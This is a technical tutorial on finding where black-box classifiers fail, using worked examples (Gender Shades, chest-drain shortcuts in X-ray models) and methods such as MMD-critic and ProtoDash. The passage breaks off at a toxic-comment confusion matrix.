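# Finding where a black-box classifier fails by means of examples

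## Classifiers, errors and failure regions

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It might assign an email to "spam" or "not spam", or a chest X-ray to "collapsed lung" or "no collapsed lung". Developers train a modern classifier on examples instead of writing its rules by hand. They collect many inputs with the right answers attached (the labels), and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers (its weights) until most of its outputs match the labels. They then run the trained classifier on a test set, which is labelled data not used in training. The error rate is the share of test inputs on which the output differs from the label, and accuracy is one minus the error rate.

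A classifier with a low overall error rate can still be wrong far more often on one recognisable kind of input. Researchers can find such kinds of input by picking out typical and untypical data points, reading through misclassified ones, grouping similar errors, or choosing new inputs and checking the predictions. None of these methods requires an account of how the classifier arrives at its outputs. Much of this work needs only black-box access, meaning that the investigator can submit inputs and read outputs but cannot inspect the weights or the activations (the intermediate numbers that the classifier computes).

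Many of these methods use an embedding to measure how similar inputs are. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network computes for each input so that similar inputs lie close together. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, compared the design of six methods. Several of these take the embedding from the classifier under study, which requires access to its internals. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, instead used CLIP, a separately trained network that embeds images and text in the same space. Methods that use an outside embedding like this need only black-box access to the classifier.

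### What an average leaves out

Take an invented classifier that decides whether a street photograph contains a pedestrian. Its test set has 10,000 images, 200 of them night scenes.

| | Images | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night scenes | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| All other images | 9,800 | 440 | 4.5% |
| Whole test set | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |

The overall error rate is the average of the group error rates, weighted by group size. Night scenes make up 2% of the data, so they can change the overall rate by at most two percentage points. It would be 4.4% if the classifier got every night scene right and 6.4% if it got every one wrong. Someone comparing two versions of the classifier by overall accuracy could easily mistake this gap for an ordinary difference in quality across all images.

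The best-known real case is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which reports 2017 tests of commercial services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a photographed face as male or female. Access was almost as limited as possible, since Microsoft and Face++ returned only a label and IBM added a confidence score. Existing collections of test faces were about 80% or more light-skinned, so Buolamwini and Gebru built a new one from official portraits of 1,270 parliamentarians in three African and three European countries, with skin types assigned by a dermatologist. Overall error rates were 6.3% for Microsoft, 10.0% for Face++ and 12.1% for IBM. On darker-skinned women they were 20.8%, 34.5% and 34.7%, while on lighter-skinned men no service exceeded 0.8%. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the portraits and between 61% and 72% of the errors.

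Poor photographs could have produced the same pattern, since the African portraits tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses. Buolamwini and Gebru analyzed South Africa separately because its portraits matched the European ones in resolution and its parliament had the widest range of skin types. Microsoft's service made no errors on South African men or lighter-skinned women, but misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women.

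By August 2018, all three companies had released new versions with much lower error on this group. Other classifiers still have the problem. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) reports tests of three gender classifiers on AI-generated faces. Two were least accurate on Black women, with accuracy as low as 32.5% on one set of images. The third, FairFace, was at least 95.5% accurate for women of every race in the test, so the task itself is not too hard.

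Buolamwini and Gebru chose skin type and gender before they started, and an audit designed this way can only find failures in groups that somebody has thought of. A breakdown by skin type and gender would not have revealed the gap reported in *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025), where two commercial gender classifiers were right on 85% of images of men with Down syndrome, compared with 94% and 97% for men in the comparison group.

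The standard example of a group that nobody had named comes from medicine. A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors commonly treat it by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist looked through the model's errors and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain in the picture. The team then labelled the test X-rays for drains and measured the model's performance again using the AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen X-ray with the disease higher than a randomly chosen one without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The AUC was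 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, which is why the overall figure looked respectable. But patients with a drain are already being treated. A detector would be most useful for untreated patients, whose condition can kill them, and the model performed worst on these patients. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues called the general phenomenon hidden stratification, in which a class in the data contains unrecognised subsets and performance differs between them.

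Later models show the same gap, though not uniformly. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models and found that five did better on images with drains; the sixth was close to guessing overall. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, looked only at small collapses. They trained a simple classifier on the embeddings from each of eight networks. With a chest tube present, two of the networks detected more than 95% of cases, but without one, all eight did no better than guessing. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, found only a small difference, with an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. However, some of their drain labels came from another model, and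 three of the five images they checked by eye were labelled "no drain" but plainly showed one. Such errors mix the two groups and may have shrunk the measured gap.

### Three conditions for a failure region

The literature has several names for nearly the same thing. Eyuboglu and colleagues write of underperforming slices, a slice being a subset of the data whose members share an attribute, and Plumb and colleagues of blindspots. A failure region, as the term is used from here on, is a set of inputs R within a body of labelled data D that meets three conditions:

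1. Performance gap: accuracy on D minus accuracy on R is greater than a stated threshold.
2. Minimum share: R makes up at least a stated fraction of D.
3. Coherence: R consists of the inputs in D that fit one description a person understands.

The gap is the obvious requirement, since without it "daytime scenes" would be a failure region. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) define it this way in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, and give 20 percentage points as an example threshold. The night scenes meet this threshold, with a gap of 95% − 70% = 25 points, but would not meet a threshold of 30. The data can't determine which threshold is right, because that depends on how serious the consequences of an error are.

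Eyuboglu and colleagues compare the region with the rest of the data instead of with all of it, and require a gap of 10 points in their experiments. The gap against all the data equals the gap against the rest multiplied by the share of the data outside the region, so the two measures differ more for larger regions. For the night scenes, the gap is 25.0 points against all the data and 25.5 against the rest. IBM's service misclassified 20.3% of women and 5.6% of men, a gap of 14.7 points. But women were 45% of the portraits, so their errors raised the overall rate to 12.1%, and the gap against that rate is only 8.2 points.

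A minimum share is necessary because tiny groups can reach high error rates by luck. If three images are drawn at random from the 10,000, about one time in seven the classifier will have got at least one of them wrong. The group's error rate is then at least 33%, enough to clear a 20-point threshold. Someone can also produce such a group on purpose by writing a sufficiently detailed description. For example, "a man with a red umbrella beside a tram" may fit only one image, and if the classifier got that image wrong, the group's error rate is 100%.

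A minimum size can exclude important failures, though. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues searched for subsets automatically, they considered only clusters of more than 100 images. They also report on a hip-fracture detector that found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones and 91.1% of those in the neck of the femur (cervical fractures). There were only 38 subtle cases and 81 cervical ones, so a minimum of 100 would have excluded both groups. Rare variants of a disease are often the serious ones.

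Coherence is the condition that people are most tempted to drop, but without it the set of all 500 errors would count as a failure region. That set has an error rate of 100%, a gap of 95 points and a 5% share of the data, so it scores better on gap and share than any real region could. But it can't help anyone decide whether to trust the prediction for a new, unlabelled photograph, because checking whether the photograph belongs to the set requires its label as well as the classifier's output. "Night scenes" can help, because anyone can see that a photograph was taken at night.

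Because of the word "fit" in the third condition, the investigator must also count the images the classifier gets right. Plumb and colleagues describe a classifier that is 90% accurate on zebras with people. A search method that looks for high error might return only the misclassified 10% of those images, and a reader would conclude that the classifier always fails on zebras with people. Similarly, a folder of only the 60 misclassified night scenes is coherent but suggests an error rate of 100%. The region includes all 200 night scenes, so its error rate is 30%.

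Coherence is a matter of degree and depends on who is looking. A radiologist understands "collapsed lungs without a drain", but the phrase may mean nothing to the engineer who runs the test.

### Scattered, ambiguous and mislabelled errors

Suppose the 500 errors fell on the images at random. Then any description that matched a reasonable number of images would pick out a group with an error rate near 5%, and there would be no failure region. That seems right, because avoiding a particular kind of photograph would not lower the error rate. For some of their experiments, Eyuboglu and colleagues simulated classifiers whose errors outside the chosen slices were random, so that there would probably be no other failure regions to find. In a finite sample, some groups will still have high error rates by chance, and telling those from real failure regions takes a separate test on new data.

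It is harder to decide whether inputs that are ambiguous even to people form a failure region. Some night photographs are so dark that people disagree about whether they show a pedestrian, so the label is little more than one annotator's opinion. If all 60 errors came from such images, "night scenes" would still meet the three conditions. It should count as a failure region, because the errors matter just as much to a driver who depends on the classifier at night, even if people would struggle with the same images. But the region would not be evidence that a better classifier is possible. To judge that, one would need to know how often people get the same images wrong.

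An error in the test results is only a disagreement between the classifier's output and the label, so when the label is wrong, the classifier may be right. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal". A radiologist's later review found that only 60% of the cases of degenerative joint disease were labelled "abnormal". A classifier that correctly called all of these cases abnormal would be marked wrong on 40% of them. The actual model had an AUC of 0.76 on these cases and 0.91 overall, and the label problem may account for part of the difference. Pedersen and colleagues found stranger problems by eye, including an X-ray of a skull labelled with lung diseases.

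The definition measures accuracy against correct labels, so a group whose accuracy gap disappears after relabelling was never a failure region, though without relabelling it looks exactly like one. Bad labels in the training data can also produce a real failure region if the classifier learns to reproduce them.

Mislabelled images, images too dark for anyone to recognise and a shortage of night scenes in the training data could each lead to the same 60 errors in 200. Methods that work from examples show where errors occur, but not why. Researchers look for causes with attribution methods, which score parts of an input by their influence on the output, and by studying the classifier's internal computation. Causes can remain uncertain even in well-studied cases. Buolamwini and Gebru pointed out that darker skin might not itself be responsible for errors, since it may go together with facial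 shapes or styles of gender presentation that were rare in the training data. With chest drains, the usual explanation is that the model treats the drain as a sign of the disease, but the collapses doctors choose to drain may also be larger and easier to see. Li and colleagues' data count against this second explanation, because the gap appeared even when only small collapses were considered, and drains were slightly more common in the smallest quarter of cases (77%) than in the largest (71%). *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examines a gap that earlier work had found between male and female patients in the detection of collapsed lungs. The gap was significant in the data as collected, but not after the researchers balanced the two sexes for drains. Naming one sex as the failure region would have located the errors correctly but led readers to collect the wrong X-rays.

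## Prototypes and criticisms as test inputs

If an investigator has time to look closely at only 100 of the 10,000 test images in the pedestrian example, a random sample would include about two of the 200 night scenes. The investigator could instead choose prototypes, which resemble many other images, and then criticisms, which come from neighbourhoods that the prototypes represent badly. *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) introduced MMD-critic, a method for choosing both. Its basic form uses only the inputs, so an investigator can run it before anyone has labelled the images. But it doesn't use the classifier's predictions either, so it doesn't steer the choice towards errors.

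### Choosing the prototypes

MMD-critic needs a kernel, which is a function that scores how similar two inputs are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel:

k(x, y) = exp(−γ‖x − y‖²)

Here ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the two inputs or their embeddings, and γ is a positive number that sets how fast similarity falls with distance. Identical inputs have a similarity of 1, and distant ones have a similarity close to 0. A large γ makes the kernel narrow, so only near neighbours count as similar.

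With a kernel in hand, one can measure how far a set of m prototypes z₁, …, zₘ departs from the n data points x₁, …, xₙ. Kim and colleagues used the squared maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = (1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/nm) Σ k(xᵢ, zⱼ) + (1/m²) Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ)

Each sum runs over all pairs. The first term is the average similarity among the data points, the middle term is twice the average similarity between the data points and the prototypes, and the last term is the average similarity among the prototypes. If every data point is a prototype, the terms cancel and the discrepancy is zero.

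The first term does not depend on the prototypes, so minimising MMD² amounts to maximising this score:

J = (2/nm) Σ k(xᵢ, zⱼ) − (1/m²) Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ)

A good set of prototypes is therefore similar to many data points, while its members are not very similar to one another. There are more than 10²⁴¹ ways to choose 100 images from 10,000, too many to try, so MMD-critic searches greedily. It repeatedly adds the point that gives the enlarged set the highest J until it has m prototypes.

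Greedy search can miss the best set, because the best first choice may not belong to it. By a classical theorem, it still reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score if the score meets three conditions: the empty set scores zero, adding a point never lowers the score, and a point adds no more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it (submodularity).

Kim and colleagues gave a condition on the kernel under which J is supposed to qualify, and Szabó (2017) derives it in lecture slides with the same title as the paper. For a Gaussian kernel, the similarity between any two different data points must be at most 1/(n³ + 2n² − 2n − 3), which is about one in a trillion for 10,000 images. With a kernel that narrow, no image counts as similar to any other, and J is close to 2/n − 1/m for every set of m prototypes, so it hardly matters which ones the search picks. Strictly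 speaking, the theorem also does not apply, because a single prototype scores about 2/n − 1, which is below the empty set's score of zero.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so greedy search may still work well with a wider kernel, but users can't count on the 63% guarantee. The documentation for Xplique's *MMDCritic*, a current implementation, recommends the Gaussian kernel on the grounds that it meets the condition. By Szabó's derivation, the Gaussian kernel does so only if it is extremely narrow and no two inputs are identical.

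### Choosing the criticisms

Once the prototypes are fixed, MMD-critic looks for places where they give the wrong impression of the data. It uses the witness function:

f(x) = (1/n) Σ k(x, xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ k(x, zⱼ)

This is the average similarity of x to the data minus its average similarity to the prototypes. A positive value means the prototypes underrepresent the area around x, and a negative value means they overrepresent it.

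The search for criticisms maximises the sum of |f(x)| over the chosen points plus a diversity term, log det K, where K is the table of similarities among the criticisms. The determinant of K is close to 1 when the criticisms are all dissimilar and falls towards 0 as any two become alike. Without this term, all the criticisms could come from one unusual region of the data.

In a small example, ten points lie on a line, with five at 0, three at 4 and two at 8. Two of the points at 0 and one of the points at 4 are the prototypes, and the kernel is so narrow that points at different positions have practically zero similarity. The witness function at each position is then the share of the data there minus the share of the prototypes there.

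| Position | Share of data | Share of prototypes | Witness function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | −0.17 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.33 | −0.03 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0 | +0.20 |

The absolute value is largest at 8, so the points there are the natural criticisms. MMD-critic would return only one of them, because the two points are identical and including both would make the determinant zero and its logarithm minus infinity. It would take a second criticism from position 0, where the absolute value is 0.17. Exact duplicates are less common in real data, and the diversity term only makes a close neighbour of a selected criticism less likely to be chosen.

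### Why a criticism is not an error

A classifier could get both points at 8 right and all five points at 0 wrong. Half of its predictions would then be errors, but the main criticism would not be among them. The table would be the same if the classifier were instead right at 0 and wrong at 8, because the formula doesn't use predictions. A criticism marks a gap in the prototypes' summary of the data, whether or not the classifier fails there.

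Kim and colleagues' results on photographs of dogs fit this reading. The criticisms included a black-and-white picture and pictures of dogs in motion or in costumes. These are unusual photographs of a breed, but a classifier might still label them correctly.

The term "criticism" comes from Bayesian model criticism, in which a statistician looks for data that a model fails to fit. In MMD-critic, that model is the set of prototypes, but readers tend to think it is the classifier. One of the paper's reviewers summarised the method as a way to find examples on which a model performs badly. Nine years later, *SAMOSA* (2025), which is about choosing data to label, still described criticisms as samples that do not fit the model well. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, a 2026 survey, correctly uses the term for data points where the prototypes fail to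 capture the distribution.

The mistake can lead to false conclusions about a classifier. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) runs MMD-critic on CIFAR, a collection of small photographs. Many of the criticisms were aeroplanes on a white background, and the survey concludes from this that the sky is important for the class. The criticisms support a different claim, that aeroplanes on a white background are unusual in CIFAR. Testing whether a classifier relies on the sky would require comparing its predictions for aeroplanes with and without sky. *Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels* (2018) describes MMD-critic as useful for exploring data but not yet extended to explaining a model.

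### Auditing a classifier with them

MMD-critic can still be the first step of an audit. The investigator uses it to choose prototypes and criticisms, runs the classifier on them, and looks for something the misclassified ones have in common. This requires only black-box access, and only the chosen inputs need labels. It works for any classifier because the selection doesn't depend on the classifier.

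Google's photo software once labelled Black people as gorillas, the sort of failure that such an audit might catch. A team can check the predicted labels of a few thousand selected images, but not of millions. If the selection included dark-skinned people, even as criticisms, the wrong label would have been hard to overlook. Their absence from the selection would also have been a warning about the data.

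In the ten-point case with errors at 0, the audit succeeds because two of the three prototypes lie at 0 and the classifier gets both wrong. Prototypes are good at exposing failures on common kinds of input, but an investigator needs less help finding those, since a random sample would also contain many such inputs. Investigators add criticisms in the hope of exposing failures on less common kinds, but this works only if failures are concentrated where the prototypes represent the data badly.

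This assumption is often reasonable, since a kind of input that is rare in the test data was probably rare in the training data too. But it fails in several situations:

- The unusual inputs may be easy. A dog in a hat is still obviously a dog, and a list of criticisms full of such pictures uses up the investigator's time.
- The failure may lie in a crowded part of the data, for instance where two classes look alike or where the training labels were wrong.
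- The kernel may not register the difference that matters. Two chest X-rays that differ only in a thin drain can be near neighbours in an embedding. A prototype with a drain then seems to represent both, and nothing marks the X-rays without one as a gap.
- The data may contain no examples of the failing kind, in which case no method of selecting from the data can find it.

Even when a criticism falls inside a failure region, the audit may miss the failure. The pedestrian classifier is wrong on 30% of night scenes, so it has a 70% chance of classifying a single night-scene criticism correctly. The diversity term makes a miss more likely because it spreads the criticisms out and tends to leave only one or two in each unusual region. An investigator who sees one error on a night scene should therefore examine many more night scenes. The error rate among the chosen inputs can't be used to estimate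 the error rate of the region or the classifier, because MMD-critic did not draw them at random.

### Whether criticisms help people

Kim and colleagues tested the examples on people in a small pilot study. Each question showed six groups of images from one kind of animal, such as red foxes and kit foxes, together with a new image that belonged to one of the groups. The participant had to say which. Jitkrittum (2017), in slides that also share the paper's title, reproduced the published results:

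| What represented each group | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| Randomly chosen images | 55% | 1.31 |
| A large set of raw images | 56% | 1.86 |

The study was very small. Kim and colleagues reported three participants with 21 questions each in their presentation, while the paper describes four men and says the first three questions were practice. Either way, each row of the table rests on fewer than 20 answers, and the advantage of adding criticisms is about two answers. People were also slower with criticisms than with prototypes alone.

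A larger study might have confirmed the benefit, but only for sorting images into groups. The task involved no classifier, and nobody looked for errors. Good examples of what a red fox can look like should help people recognise red foxes, but they may not help people notice that a classifier fails on foxes in snow.

The reviews of *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* (2016) on its page at NIPS, the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS, raise further objections. One reviewer thought that choosing criticisms looked like outlier detection, the long-established task of finding data points unlike the rest. Kim and colleagues had compared MMD-critic with other ways of choosing prototypes but with no outlier method, and the reviewer called the baselines "straw-men". Another reviewer suspected that randomly chosen criticisms might have helped the participants just as much.

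Both objections seem fair. The pilot study had no condition that combined prototypes with criticisms from another source, so its results can't show that the witness function caused the improvement. Kim and colleagues listed a comparison with outlier methods as future work. Even with those comparisons, the pilot study could not have shown how many failure regions each kind of selection exposes for the same number of inspected images, which is what matters for an audit.

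Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, ran a bigger version of the sorting task on images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Online workers saw six classes, each represented by six images, and assigned a new image to one of the classes. Each class's images were either six prototypes or three prototypes and three criticisms. Stock and Cisse kept 1,600 answers across seven conditions.

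| How the images were chosen | Prototypes only | Prototypes and criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| MMD-critic | 53.2% | 50.6% |
| The classifier's confidence | 52.4% | 49.4% |
| Adversarial steps | 55.0% | 57.1% |

Accuracy with random images was 49.8%. Stock and Cisse wrote that adding criticisms "always helps", but in their results accuracy fell when they added MMD-critic's criticisms and rose only with the adversarial ones. None of this is firm evidence, because most of the differences are smaller than the uncertainty they give for each figure, about 3.2 points. Still, the 12-point benefit in the pilot study did not reappear.

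### Criticisms that depend on the classifier

The "adversarial steps" in the table are Stock and Cisse's own method. An adversarial step changes an image very slightly in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. Images that ResNet-101, a widely used image classifier, still got right after ten steps became prototypes, and those it got wrong after one step became criticisms. These criticisms can be common or rare images, as long as the classifier is close to making a mistake on them, so they are not criticisms in Kim and colleagues' sense. Computing the steps also requires access to the classifier's weights.

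Stock and Cisse applied the method to ImageNet's basketball class. In the training set, 53% of the images showed at least one Black person and 55% showed at least one white person. But among the prototypes they inspected, 78% showed a Black person and 44% a white person. Among the criticisms, about 20% showed a Black person and 90% a white person.

This suggested that the classifier treated the presence of Black people as a sign of basketball. To check, Stock and Cisse collected pairs of similar photographs from the internet that differed most visibly in the skin colour of the people. The classifier labelled every picture with a Black person as basketball and gave the other picture in each pair a different label. They also noticed that it often labelled pictures of Asian people dressed in red as "ping-pong ball", and street lamps against a blue sky as "traffic light".

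The basketball finding is the best example in this literature of selected images suggesting a failure hypothesis that someone then tested on new inputs. But the test was weak, because Stock and Cisse chose the pairs themselves, did not say how many they tried, and reported no error rates for basketball images with and without Black people. They therefore did not measure a performance gap, and the size of the failure region is still unknown.

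Stock and Cisse stopped using MMD-critic after the sorting task, so it would also be wrong to credit it with the discovery. An investigator with only black-box access could try their simpler alternative, which treated images with confidence above 0.9 as prototypes and those below 0.1 as criticisms. They tested it only on sorting, where its criticisms did no better than random images.

### How the settings move the criticisms

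The investigator has to choose how many prototypes to ask for, and the list of criticisms can change completely with the number. In the ten-point case a person picked the prototypes by hand. Left to itself, greedy search proceeds like this:

| Prototypes | MMD² | Witness at 0 | Witness at 4 | Witness at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.380 | −0.50 | +0.30 | +0.20 |
| 0, 4 | 0.080 | 0 | −0.20 | +0.20 |
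| 0, 4, 8 | 0.047 | +0.17 | −0.03 | −0.13 |
| 0, 0, 4, 8 | 0.005 | 0 | +0.05 | −0.05 |

With three prototypes, one of the points at 8 becomes a prototype, and the first criticism is a point at 0, the most common position in the data. An outlier detector would be unlikely to choose that point, so the reviewer's suspicion that MMD-critic and outlier detection are the same is not quite right. But this difference is hardly an advantage for MMD-critic if the aim is to find rare kinds of input.

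One rule of thumb is to plot MMD² against the number of prototypes and stop where the curve flattens, which here would be at four. A fifth prototype raises MMD² to at least 0.020 wherever it lies, because five equally weighted points can't match shares of 50%, 30% and 20% as well as four can. Another approach is to choose the number of prototypes based on how many images people have time to inspect.

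The width of the kernel matters just as much. With the same data and hand-picked prototypes, widening the kernel until points 4 apart have a similarity of 0.7 changes the witness function to −0.142 at 0, −0.010 at 4 and +0.137 at 8, so the first criticism moves from 8 to 0. Someone using prototypes to build a classifier can tune the width by measuring the classifier's accuracy, but an investigator who only wants a good list of images to inspect has no such measure.

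A third difficulty is that the Gaussian kernel adds up differences over all features, whether or not they matter for the task. If the features are raw pixels, a street photograph with a wide black border is far from every photograph without one and may well become a criticism, even if the classifier ignores borders. But a pedestrian who covers only a few dozen pixels barely affects the distance.

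Embeddings help with this, and Kim and colleagues used one with 2,048 numbers per image for their dog images. The example in Xplique's documentation takes the embedding from a late layer of the classifier under study. The selection then reflects what the classifier responds to, but this requires more than black-box access. Such an embedding may also hide failures. If a classifier mistakes night-time images of pedestrians for empty streets, its late layers probably place those images among the empty streets, where existing prototypes seem to represent them well. An embedding from a separate network is less likely to hide these failures, though it will miss some distinctions too.

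### Weighted prototypes

MMD-critic gives every prototype the same weight, which is why four prototypes could match the ten points better than five. *ProtoDash* (Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi, 2017) removes this restriction by giving each prototype its own weight of zero or more, and minimises the same discrepancy. At each step, it scores every candidate by its average similarity to the data minus its weighted similarity to the prototypes already chosen. It adds the candidate with the highest score, then recalculates all the weights.

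That quantity is the witness function with weighted prototypes. ProtoDash therefore takes as its next prototype the point that the current prototypes under-represent most, which MMD-critic might have reported as a criticism. On the ten points it picks 0, then 4, then 8, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The discrepancy is then zero, so no under-represented point is left to report as a criticism. Gurumoorthy and colleagues therefore define criticisms differently, as the examples with the least weight or the farthest from the prototypes. Here the point at 8 has the least weight, which is a more natural answer than MMD-critic gave with three prototypes.

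ProtoDash works with any symmetric positive definite kernel, a much broader class than MMD-critic's condition allows, and it has a different guarantee. The weighted score is not submodular, but Gurumoorthy and colleagues proved that it is close enough ("weakly submodular") for greedy search to reach a fraction 1 − exp(−3cr/4C) of the best score. The number r measures how close the score is to being submodular, while c and C depend on the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the similarity table, restricted to small sets of points. When some inputs are near-duplicates, c is close to zero, and so is the guaranteed fraction. If c were a tenth of C, and r no larger than the proof ensures, the guaranteed fraction would be only 0.7%. In their experiments, though, ProtoDash performed almost as well as a slower search that tries out every candidate in full.

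ProtoDash can also choose prototypes from one data set to represent another, which may be its most useful addition for someone testing a classifier. Gurumoorthy and colleagues tried this with handwritten digits. They had the method choose 200 images from a mixed collection of 1,500 to represent sets in which one digit was increasingly common. When a set consisted of a single digit, ProtoDash chose almost only images of that digit, while MMD-critic's choice stayed the same. A hospital could use ProtoDash to select the labelled X-rays from a public collection that best represent its own patients' unlabelled X-rays, and then check the classifier on them. The selected X-rays would be closer to the hospital's own cases, but they would still reveal errors only to the extent that the classifier fails on such cases.

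### Using labels and predictions in the selection

The selection can use correct labels without using a classifier. One variant of Kim and colleagues' kernel sets the similarity between inputs of different classes to zero. An older method by Bien and Tibshirani, which *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* restates as an optimisation problem, draws a ball of fixed radius around each prototype. It penalises examples that lie in no ball of their own class and examples that lie in a ball of another class. Examples of the second kind are close to typical members of the wrong class, and they seem more likely to be misclassified than examples that are merely far from everything.

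Kim and colleagues suggested measuring similarity with kernels that depend on the classifier under study. *Tree Space Prototypes* (2016) does something similar for random forests, which classify an input by letting many decision trees vote. Each tree sends an input down a series of branches to an end point, and two inputs count as similar if many trees send them to the same one. In Karolczak's three-tree example in *Explainable AI*, two inputs are at a distance of 1/3 if they end up together in two trees and 2/3 if they do so in only one. Features that the forest ignores no longer affect the distance, which solves the problem of the black borders.

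In two later papers, *This part looks alike this* (2025) and *Alike Parts* (2026), a prototype is a data point together with the label that the classifier predicted for it. Both build on A-PETE, a 2024 method that chooses the number of prototypes automatically. *Learning to Explain* (2025) applies a related idea to text, fitting prototypes to approximate a large language model's classifications. *Alike Parts* calls the classifier a black box in the sense that people can't follow its workings, but computing the tree distance requires more than black-box access.

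When a prototype carries a predicted label, anyone who knows the correct label can see whether the prediction is wrong. Such an error is more informative than most because the prototype represents a group of inputs that the classifier treats alike. But these methods aim to reproduce the classifier's behaviour, and the usual test is how often the nearest prototype's label matches the classifier's prediction. The pedestrian classifier misclassifies 60 night scenes out of 10,000 images. If a set of prototypes gave the correct label for all 60, it would miss the failure entirely but lose only 0.6 percentage points of agreement.

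## What a list of misclassified examples shows

An investigator with a labelled test set can list all the classifier's errors on it by comparing each output with its label, without using prototypes or criticisms. The simplest way to look for a failure region is to read that list, but few people read all of it. *Errudite* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) looked at ten papers that analysed the errors of language-processing models. For each paper, the researchers had read between 50 and 200 errors, often less than 5% of the total. What they could learn from so few depends on how they picked them.

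### Random samples, loss and confusion matrices

In a random sample of errors, each attribute appears at about the same rate as it does among all the errors. Night scenes account for 60 of the pedestrian classifier's 500 errors, so a random sample of 100 will include about 12 of them, probably enough for a reader to notice. A region with a quarter as many errors would contribute only about three. Johnson and colleagues use a random sample of errors as the naive baseline that more elaborate methods should beat.

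Another option is to put the most confident mistakes first by sorting the errors by loss. The loss of an example is −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gave to the labelled class. A probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6, and a probability of 0.45 gives a loss of 0.8. Sorting by loss requires confidence scores as well as predicted labels. It is useful when people or other software act on the classifier's confidence, because confident mistakes then do the most damage. But the order doesn't reflect how common each kind of error is. If the classifier typically gives the right answer a probability of 0.45 in night scenes, the misclassified ones will sit near the bottom of the list, even if there are many of them.

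A confusion matrix is a table that counts inputs by label and classifier output. For the pedestrian classifier, one cell counts missed pedestrians and another counts false alarms, which have very different consequences. When there are many classes, a cell with many errors points to a pair of classes that the classifier mixes up. However, the matrix has rows and columns only for the classes, not for conditions such as night, so the failure on night scenes would not show up until someone looked at the images in the cells.

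### How a share of errors misleads

Suppose a classifier gets 500 of 10,000 test images wrong, an error rate of 5%. Sorted by scene, the errors are 200 daylight streets, 60 night scenes and 240 images of other kinds. Daylight streets account for 40% of the errors and night scenes for 12%, but this doesn't show that the classifier does worse on daylight streets. The test set contains 4,000 daylight streets, so their error rate is 200/4,000, or 5%, the same as the average.

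The general relation follows from counting. If a group has a share s of the E errors and a share d of the N images, it contains sE errors among dN images. Dividing the first number by the second gives:

error rate in the group = (s / d) × overall error rate

This is Bayes' theorem, P(error | A) = P(A | error) × P(error) / P(A), where A is the attribute that defines the group.

| | Share of errors (s) | Share of data (d) | s / d | Error rate |
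|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight streets | 40% | 40% | 1 | 5% |
| Night scenes | 12% | 2% | 6 | 30% |
| Other images | 48% | 58% | 0.83 | 4.1% |

Treating s, the share of errors that have an attribute, as an error rate is an example of the base-rate fallacy, because it ignores d, the share of all images that have the attribute. The performance gap is the overall error rate times (s/d − 1). If the overall error rate is 5%, s/d must be greater than 5 for the gap to exceed a threshold of 20 points. Since s can't exceed 100%, an attribute shared by 20% or more of the images can't meet that threshold, even if every error has it.

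A list of errors contains no information about d, so the investigator also has to look at correctly classified inputs of the same kind. A random 100 of the 9,500 correctly classified images would include about 40 daylight streets, which is enough to drop the suspicion about them. It would include only one or two night scenes, since there are 140 in the whole test set. That suggests a problem at night, but one or two scenes are far too few to estimate an error rate, so the investigator should then count all the night scenes in the test set.

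The share of errors still matters for reducing the total number of errors. Classifying every night scene correctly would remove 60 errors, while halving the error rate on daylight streets would remove 100. The error-analysis tool described in Microsoft's *Assess errors in machine learning models* therefore shows each group's share of errors (s), which it calls "error coverage", along with the group's "error rate" and size.

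The fallacy is easy to commit with a confusion matrix as well. Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested a classifier of toxic comments on 4,000 examples:

| | Flagged as toxic | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic (316) | 196 | 120 |
| Not toxic (3,684) | 118 | 3,566 |

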